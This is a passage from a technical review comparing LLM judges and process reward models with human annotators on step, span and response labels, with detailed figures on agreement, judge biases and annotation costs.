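| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

GPT-5's results on single steps correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.7. The two experts who labelled agent runs for Fan and colleagues had a kappa of 0.767, though on very different material. These LLM judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

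The weaker judges did far worse than their earlier results suggested. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, and the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3. The reward model's 37.3 on this test is above chance, but it isn't accurate enough to label olympiad proofs. Pandit and colleagues describe that score as significantly below random guessing, which they put at 50, but 50 is the baseline for a yes-or-no question. Here a guesser would have to name the right step, and with nine steps per solution, about the average in this test, would score at most 12.5.

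A judge's score on these tests also doesn't directly indicate how useful its labels are for training. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources, the judge itself scored 61.2 on ProcessBench with a majority vote over eight attempts, but the reward model trained on its labels scored only 46.5. The comparison ranks datasets by how well they work as training material and doesn't measure how often the judge agreed with people.

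Trained reward models still seem to depend heavily on good step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the strongest overall ProcessBench result among the reward models it compared, and attributed this to additional large-scale step supervision. A model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1. The Qwen model's labels were also automatic, but Zhang and colleagues had kept only solutions on which rollouts and an LLM judge agreed. The comparison is therefore between carefully filtered automatic labels and poor ones, not between human and automatic labels.

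### Spans and sentences

Agreement on spans depends heavily on how it is measured. If a person marks "only" in the false sentence about the Moon, and a judge marks "the only moon in the solar system", they have found the same mistake. But only one of the judge's seven words matches the human mark, so the standard word-level F1 is 0.25, and kappa over the sentence's twelve words is 0.12. If the unit is the sentence, they agree completely.

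A judge's low agreement with a human annotator means little unless we know how well a second person would agree with that annotator on the same text. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement between people on exact spans, so a judge that rarely matched one of those annotators might still be as good as another annotator. A fair test would have several people mark the same text, then compare the judge's average agreement with them to their average agreement with each other. If the two are equal, the judge is interchangeable with a person by that measure.

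The comparison is clearer for sentence labels. Wu and colleagues' factual reward model was 77.8% accurate, which corresponds to a kappa of around 0.5, compared with about 0.8 between workers. The model was small and dates from 2023, and the workers labelled a different set of answers. The result suggests a minimum level of agreement with humans for current judges, which can reason about a claim before they label it.

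The accuracy figures in *TLCR* and *Text2Grad* don't help here, because they measure agreement with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not with people.

### Whole and unfinished responses

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) compared the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with human choices on 100 pairs of responses. The LLM judges preferred the response from the larger of two Llama models in 66% of the pairs, and people preferred it in 63%. The judges and people chose the same response in only 74% of the pairs, but their overall preference rates were close because the disagreements ran in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

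The kappa is about 0.43, close to the 0.47 that CH-Wang and colleagues found between people on long answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the combined judgement is a reliable stand-in for the true quality of a response. It may be good enough for estimating which model is better, but it is less reassuring for training on individual labels, since about a quarter of them would differ from the human ones.

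The small test by Rashid and colleagues (2024) gives some direct evidence on preferences between unfinished responses. An ordinary reward model matched people's choices on about half of the truncated summaries. But that model scored text without reasoning about it, and an LLM judge with clear instructions might do much better.

Results on complete responses show little about how well LLM judges and people agree on prefixes. When comparing prefixes, a person and a judge may interpret "better" differently and disagree even if each is right under their own interpretation. Before testing agreement between them, researchers would have to give both the same explicit question, then check whether people agree with each other.

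The evidence on step verdicts is more useful when two next steps follow the same text and only one of them is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on Hard2Verify imply that it approved about 88% of correct steps and caught about 79% of incorrect ones. If its errors on the two steps were independent, its verdicts would rank the pair correctly 69% of the time and backwards 3% of the time. In the other 28%, both steps would get the same verdict, so there would be no preference. The scores don't measure how well a judge could rank two correct steps.

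The table puts the main results side by side:

| Label | Design | Agreement between people | Models against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong step (Zheng and colleagues) | 3,400 maths solutions; experts had reference solutions | First three experts agreed on 66% of the solutions kept | F1 of 87.9 for o1-mini, 61.9 for GPT-4o |
| Every step, real errors (Pandit and colleagues) | 1,860 steps from olympiad solutions | Labels checked in three rounds of review | Balanced accuracy of 86.5% for GPT-5 |
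| Every step, planted errors (Song and colleagues) | 83,456 steps, with errors written by GPT-4o | People scored 83.8 against the planted labels | Best models scored 68.8 against the same labels |
| Factual errors in sentences (Wu and colleagues) | Answers based on Wikipedia passages | 92%, kappa about 0.8 | 77.8% for a small trained reward model |
| Whole-response comparison (Chen and colleagues) | 100 pairs from two Llama models | – | 74% for three LLMs combined |
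| Whole-response comparison (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Users' own queries, with and without memories | Same person chose the same side 68.0% of the time | 59.6% for an LLM judge, on clear preferences |
| Prefix comparison (Rashid and colleagues) | 30 truncated pairs of summaries | – | 43–50% for an ordinary reward model, without ties |

### Where judges go wrong

The most common failure in these tests is approving bad steps. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it approved about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. In PRMBench, the reward model ReasonEval-7B was right on 95.5% of correct steps and 21.2% of incorrect ones. Even GPT-4o was right on 82.9% of correct steps and 58.2% of incorrect ones. In the PRMBench category that contains only correct solutions, MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 and people scored 96.2. MetaMath-13B's overall score was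 49.4, no better than random labelling.

LLM judges often accept a claim because it sounds plausible. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for one input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. The human annotator rejected the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, approved it without mentioning the gap. Another solution split a proof into cases and left one out, and the same judge also found nothing wrong.

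A reward model can learn this leniency from its training labels. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained on the LLM judge's labels approved more sound solutions but found fewer errors than the one trained on human labels in all four parts of ProcessBench. On OlympiadBench, it approved 97.1% of sound solutions and found 24.7% of errors, compared with 87.3% and 35.7% for the model trained on human labels. The training datasets contained different solutions, so leniency in the labels may not be the only cause.

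Most judges flag too few errors, but some flag too many, so a trainer can't assume that a judge's flags are reliable. GPT-4o reported errors in 42% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B identified 79.7% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench but only 30.1% of the correct ones.

#### Position and self-preference

Chen and colleagues, like Tamber and colleagues, showed each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first response. Judging a single step avoids this order effect, but the step's position in the solution could still matter. Song and colleagues found that proprietary LLMs spotted errors about equally well at early and late steps, while trained reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, did better on later ones and so are more likely to leave early errors unpenalized.

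Judges may also favour their own writing. Chen and colleagues measured this by subtracting the win rate that three combined LLM judges gave a model's responses from the win rate that the model gave them itself. This keeps a good model from looking biased just because its responses are better. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters but 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Style accounts for some of the bias, since the gap for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when another model rewrote both responses in the same "attractive" style. However, the method will underestimate a model's bias if the three combined judges favour the same style as the model.

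These results are for whole responses. Self-preference might be weaker for single mathematical steps, which leave less room for style, but the Hard2Verify data on this are ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were hard to detect.

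#### References, difficulty and effort

The human labels in these tests often depended on information that the LLM judges didn't have. Even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions. The models didn't get them. Judges might do better than their published scores if they had references too, and people would probably do worse than theirs without them.

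Both human annotators and LLM judges find errors less reliably in harder problems. The first three experts agreed on 66.7% of the flawed solutions in GSM8K and 47.8% in the harder Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o's F1 fell from 79.2 to 53.5. The flawed Omni-MATH solutions were also longer, averaging 8.6 steps compared with 5.3 for GSM8K. Length may therefore contribute to the decline, but these data can't isolate its effect.

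LLM judges label steps better when they reason more before giving a verdict. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120B's F1 on single steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Pandit and colleagues also combined votes from up to 16 runs of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, at its lowest reasoning setting, but saw no meaningful improvement, probably because the model made much the same mistakes each time.

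Judges' scores also depend on how the task is worded. When judges had to label every step and the researchers worked out the first error from those labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and amount of reasoning, and a trainer who changes either should check the judge again.

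### Agreement between judges

Comparing LLM judges with each other is much cheaper than comparing them with people, and researchers sometimes present the result as a check on label quality. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges from different developers label answers to legal questions. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the retrieved documents supported an answer. But the judges called 86% of answers fully supported, so chance agreement was 74.7%, and kappa was only 0.379. They agreed 94.2% of the time on whether an answer was correct, and because chance agreement was the same, kappa was 0.771.

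Franzone and colleagues then rebuilt their preference pairs from the other judges' labels. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and changed in only 1.2%. This is good evidence that the dataset doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. It doesn't show whether a lawyer would agree with the labels, since all four judges could make the same mistake.

Disagreement between LLM judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges disagree about whether a document supports an answer, at least one is wrong, so that case is useful for a person to check. When all the judges agree, they may still all be wrong, and a trainer needs some human labels to find out how often that happens.

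### When the human label is wrong

Scoring LLM labels against human labels assumes that the human labels are right. In mathematics, this assumption can sometimes be tested by checking the final answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the fewer than 1% of solutions in which annotators had found no error but the final answer did not match the reference answer, since either the annotators had missed something or the reference answer was wrong. This check cannot detect missed errors in solutions that reach the right answer. The kappa of 0.34 in the study by Uesato and colleagues suggests that people are also less reliable on these solutions.

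On hard problems, solutions with right answers often contain errors. Experts found an error in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and approved the other 241. If they overlooked an error in 12 of those, a judge that found every error would score 95% instead of 100% on the approved solutions. As judges improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the human labels.

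Labels can be wrong even when the errors are planted. Song and colleagues had five volunteers check 10% of PRMBench, and they judged just over 92% of GPT-4o's changes correct and reasonable. Up to 8% of the cases may therefore have labels that don't fit the text. The human score could be lower partly because people correctly disagreed with some of these labels.

Researchers can estimate how often the judge is right and the human label is wrong by giving disputed items to another expert without revealing which label came from the judge. They also need to recheck a sample of items on which the judge and the human label agree. Reviewing only the disputes could raise the judge's score but never lower it, because it would miss the cases in which both are wrong.

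When a preference is a matter of taste, the share of people who prefer each item is a better target for an LLM judge than a single label, because there may be no single right label. If 6 out of 10 people prefer one opening to another, a judge that gives it a probability of 0.6 describes their preferences more accurately than a judge that gives it a probability of 1, even though both would choose the same opening.

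## What the labels cost

An annotation project mostly pays for people's time, and one careful reading of a response can produce one label or twenty. A low price per label may therefore only mean that the project collected many labels per reading. Labels on the same response partly repeat each other. If one sentence misstates how the Moon turns, the next may build on the mistake, so labeling that next sentence adds less information than labeling a new response would.

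### From labels to useful labels

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with this formula:

useful labels = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, m is the number per response, and ρ is the correlation between two labels on the same response. When ρ is 0, every label counts in full, and when ρ is 1, each response provides only one useful label, however many the annotator wrote. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times larger for correlated labels than for independent ones. It is only a rough guide for training a reward model, which is not the same as estimating an average. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula implies that a response can never provide more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, useful labels.

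Wu and colleagues paid an average of $1.65 per question for ranking four answers and the same for marking one. Each task cost about $4,680 for the 2,835 questions in the training data.

| | Ranking four answers | Marking one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 14,981 pairs | 15,438 on sub-sentences and 5,011 on sentences |
| Labels per question | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Cost per label | $0.31 | $0.23 |
| Useful labels if ρ = 0.3 | 6,555 | 7,140 |
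| Cost per useful label | $0.71 | $0.66 |

A label on part of an answer costs 27% less than a pair before the correction and 8% less after it. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. If it were 0.34 for part labels and still 0.3 for pairs, the two would cost the same. But pairs could easily be more correlated than part labels, because someone who prefers the first answer to the second, and the second to the third, has nearly settled the choice between the first and the third.

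Counting every part label makes marks look cheap, because workers produced 56% of those labels by leaving text unmarked. Dividing the cost by only the 8,979 segments with a marked fault gives $0.52 each. But the same $1.65 also paid for the rewritten answers from which Wu and colleagues computed 6,821 completeness pairs. Neither price includes the time the researchers spent screening and monitoring workers.

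### The claim of nine times faster

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per training pair than plain comparison. An annotator takes 455 seconds to mark two responses and choose the better one, which produces 10.4 pairs on average. One pair is the annotator's choice, and the other 9.4 come from the model's rewrites of disliked spans, which no person judged. That is 44 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a choice alone.

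Correlation among the pairs reduces the protocol's speed advantage. If ρ is 0.3, the 10.4 pairs provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the protocol is 2.5 times as fast as plain comparison. If ρ is 0.6, it is 1.4 times as fast. The experiments suggest a high correlation, since a model trained on all 1,303 adjacent pairs was barely better than one trained on 277 of them.

A fairer calculation counts one pair per response, the original and its final rewrite. Marking two responses gives two such pairs, so each pair takes 228 seconds of human time, compared with 419 for an A/B choice. Human judges also rated the model trained on these pairs higher, at 1612 against 1465. The protocol seems to produce pairs nearly twice as fast, and those pairs are probably better.

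The A/B model, rated 1465, is the right baseline for measuring what the marks add. CH-Wang and colleagues instead cite a rise in rating from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time, but the model rated 1612 had also learned from the marks. Using the A/B model as the baseline makes their case stronger.

### When detail is cheap and when it isn't

The full protocol took 36 seconds longer than a plain comparison. In that time, annotators marked about ten spans and ticked about 40 reasons, which works out to 3.5 seconds per span. Few people could highlight and tick that quickly, so the marking probably replaced some of the thinking that a plain comparison requires. Finer labels should add little time when annotators already have to read closely and an ordinary reader can see the faults.

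Labels for parts of a response cost much more when judging a part takes far longer than reading it. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad problems. That is about 16 minutes per step and 2.5 hours per solution, including three rounds of review. At an assumed $50 an hour, each step would cost about $13 and the whole set $25,000, yet the set would be tiny as training data. Much of this expense comes from the difficulty of the material, since someone comparing two whole proofs would also have to check both. Step labels look expensive mainly when compared with labels for problems that have a known answer, where a program can label the whole solution for almost nothing.

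Agent runs have the same imbalance. A program can often test whether the agent completed its task, while a person who labels the steps has to follow the entire run. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding faulty steps in multi-agent systems, notes that step labels are often expensive to collect at scale for deployed systems. The benchmark avoids this labour by generating puzzles for which a program can determine the correct result of each step, but this method works only for tasks built for the purpose.

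Exact boundaries are expensive for a different reason. Drawing them is quick, but one person's marks are unreliable, so a project has to pay several people to mark the same text. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, agreement between annotators was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections, which took about five times as long. If those figures are roughly the correlation between two annotators, the average of k annotators has a reliability of

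kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

where α is the agreement between two of them. Five people marking the same sentence would reach 0.56, so they would cost about as much as one person correcting it and be about as reliable. Agreement on exact positions, which these figures don't measure, is presumably lower and would take more annotators to fix.

### Rollouts against a judge

Machine labels cost far less than human ones, but some methods generate many more tokens than others. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 50 tokens each, and rollout labelling continues it eight times from the end of every step but the last. One continuation has about 450 tokens from step 1, 400 from step 2, and so on down to 50 from step 9. That adds up to 2,250 tokens for one continuation from each step, or 18,000 for all eight. An LLM judge might cover the same solution in one critique of 1,000 tokens.

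Prices per token vary widely between models. The table uses two illustrative prices, $0.50 per million output tokens for a small model and $10 for a large one.

| Method | Tokens written | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts from each step | 18,000 | $0.009 | $0.18 |
| One critique | 1,000 | $0.0005 | $0.01 |
| Eight critiques, with a vote | 8,000 | $0.004 | $0.08 |

At these prices, rollouts from the small model cost about the same as one critique from the large model, and a vote among eight large-model critiques costs nine times as much as the rollouts. A trainer with a weak but cheap completer may therefore save nothing by switching to a judge if the judge has to be strong. Even the most expensive entry costs under two cents per step, compared with $0.23 for a crowd worker's label on part of an answer. Each call to the judge also includes the instructions, the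 problem and the solution as input, which adds to the cost.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, give measured lengths for about a million solutions to maths problems. The average solution had 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote 1,920 tokens per critique. They estimate the tokens for rollouts as

steps × 8 × (solution length / 2)

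which comes to about 22,100 per solution. This is slightly too high, because it includes continuations from the last step, where there is nothing left to write. On their figures, rollouts cost as much as 11 or 12 critiques of equal price per token. Harder problems narrow the gap, since judges tend to reason longer on them.

*Annotrace* (2026), a tool for annotating agent runs, reports that a model labels a run in three to five seconds for a fraction of a cent. That price can't hold for very long runs, since just reading 300,000 tokens at $0.10 per million would cost three cents. There is also little evidence of the labels' quality. Two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers about six runs, but this doesn't show whether a person would agree with either.

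### Labelling only the uncertain solutions

A trainer can also save money by choosing which solutions to label. Duan and colleagues built a process reward model, ActPRM, with many output heads on one shared network. Each head starts from different random values and estimates the probability that a step is correct. The program sends a solution to the judge if either of these holds at any step up to the first predicted error:

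- The heads' average probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95.
- The standard deviation between the heads exceeds 0.005.

In the mug solution, 72 − 5 becomes 65. If the heads' scores average 0.99 for step 1 and 0.80 for step 2, the program sends the solution to the judge. But if every head scores every step close to 1, the program skips the solution, and the reward model is never trained on a label for the mistake.

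In a test with 100,000 solutions, labelling only the uncertain half gave a ProcessBench score of 67.3. This matched the score from labelling all of them and was 3.3 points higher than the score from labelling a random half. Duan and colleagues then used this filter to choose which of 1.06 million new solutions to label. They labelled 563,030, which was 47% fewer than labelling them all, and the final model scored 75.0.

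They also report that this model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5, at 6% of its annotation cost. That model came from Zhang and colleagues, who labelled every solution with both rollouts and a judge. Applying the cost formulas of Duan and colleagues to each scheme shows where the saving comes from:

| Scheme | Solutions labelled | Tokens for labels | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
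| Rollouts and a judge (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 860,000 | 20.7 billion | 100% |
| Judge with four prompts (UniversalPRM) | 690,000 | 5.3 billion | 26% |
| One critique each, no selection (hypothetical) | 860,000 | 1.7 billion | 8% |
| One critique each, uncertain solutions only (ActPRM) | 624,000 | 1.2 billion | 6% |

Dropping the rollouts would have cut the token total to 8% even without selection, so the 47% to 50% savings are a better measure of what selection achieves. The totals also leave out the tokens used to write the solutions. ActPRM needed a larger pool of solutions, so counting those tokens raises its share from 6% to about 9%. A token from a 32-billion-parameter judge also may not cost the same as a token from the model that wrote the rollouts.

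Selection would save more money where experts write the labels, but people are also better able to catch the confident mistakes that this filter skips. Lightman and colleagues targeted such mistakes by labelling high-scoring solutions that reached wrong answers, which requires knowing the correct answers. A trainer who doesn't know them could label a small random sample of the skipped solutions.

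Choosing more varied problems may also help. Duan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems performed better than one trained on 369,000 samples from PRM800K, which covers only about 12,000 problems. They conclude that variety matters more than the number of labels. The correlation formula may explain why, since solutions to the same problem tend to fail in the same places. But variety may not account for the whole difference, because QwQ-32B labelled the first dataset while people labelled PRM800K, and different models wrote the solutions.

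### People checking LLM labels

Another way to save money is to have a model draft the labels and a person check them. The clearest measurement of the time saved comes from chemistry. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025), four annotators recorded chemical reactions from published graphics, first by correcting a model-based system's output and then from scratch. Correcting saved 0.397 hours (about 24 minutes) per graphic, worth $11.90 at $30 an hour, while the model calls cost $0.11. Because the annotators did the correcting first, practice should have sped up their work from scratch and reduced the measured saving.

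Reasoning is harder to check than a drawn reaction shown next to its source. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps, and its researchers judged manual annotation alone too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed the complete runs and decided every label. This saved them the drafting, but they still had to read the runs. In *Counsel* (2026), people checking errors that LLM judges had flagged took about 20 minutes per run on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 30 minutes on DA-Code, a test of data analysis. At that pace, two people reviewing each of the 1,184 failed coding runs would need roughly 800 to 1,200 hours between them.

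Checking only the flagged errors is cheaper than reviewing everything, but it can't be relied on to find errors that the judge approved, which are more common. Draft labels can also influence the people who check them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measures this by comparing each model's proposed critical step with the majority choice of three annotators. A high match rate could mean that the drafts were accurate or that they swayed the annotators, so a project also has to pay for some labels from people who haven't seen the drafts. It may be able to save money by using a third annotator on fewer runs. On one set of runs, the three annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.91, so the third opinion probably added little.

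A trainer who only needs to know how good the LLM labels are can check a sample. If a judge mislabels 10% of steps, 400 independent checks will estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Drawing each check from a different solution adds reading time, because a person can't judge step 7 without reading steps 1 to 6. At the pace of Pandit and colleagues, 500 hours would cover one random step in each of about 400 solutions, if the checker reads half of each solution on average. The same time would cover every step in 200 solutions, or 1,860 steps. If errors within a solution have a correlation of 0.3, those 1,860 labels estimate the error rate as precisely as 533 independent ones, so checking complete solutions is the better use of the money.

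Human labels can also guide an LLM that labels much more data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for whole-response comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They tested a reward model on pairs that people had verified, then automatically searched for similar unverified pairs for LLMs to label. They looked for up to eight for each pair the model got wrong. For each pair it got right, they looked for up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct choice. The LLMs also saw similar pairs with human labels as examples.

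In a one-round test, filtering the data with LLMs alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the LLMs' prompts improved on plain LLM labelling by 0.9 points. This approach needs far fewer human labels than checking every pair, but it gave less than half the benefit of human filtering.

The quality of the human work mattered too. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 when they had search engines and LLM assistants as well. Each group of labels covered different data, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the quick labels may have added nothing. The slower labels surely cost more each, but they would have to take more than eight times as long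 for the quick ones to give more improvement per hour. Nobody has run the same experiment on step labels.

### Times and prices side by side

The human figures come from projects with different tasks, pay and review standards, so they are more useful for planning a budget than for ranking label types.

| Label | Labeller | Time or price | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from ranking four answers (Wu and colleagues) | Crowd workers | 6 minutes and $1.65 per question; $0.31 per pair | Correlation between pairs; screening and monitoring |
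| Marks and a rewrite for one answer (Wu and colleagues) | Crowd workers | 6 minutes and $1.65 per question; $0.23 per part label | Correlation between labels; screening and monitoring |
| Choice between two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Annotators | 419 seconds | Pay; unusually slow items |
| The same choice plus marked spans (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Annotators | 455 seconds | Pay; unusually slow items; the model's rewriting |
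| Every step of an olympiad solution (Pandit and colleagues) | Mathematics experts | About 2.5 hours per solution; 16 minutes per step | Pay |
| Checks of errors flagged in an agent run (*Counsel*) | People, after LLM judges | 20 to 30 minutes | Errors that no judge flagged; the cost of the judges |
| Eight rollouts from each step (Duan and colleagues) | Completer model | About 22,100 tokens per solution | Price per token; writing the solution |
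| One critique of a solution (Duan and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | About 1,920 tokens per solution | Price per token; the judge's input; repeated votes |
| Labels on an agent run (*Annotrace*) | LLM | 3 to 5 seconds; a fraction of a cent | Human checks of accuracy; very long runs |
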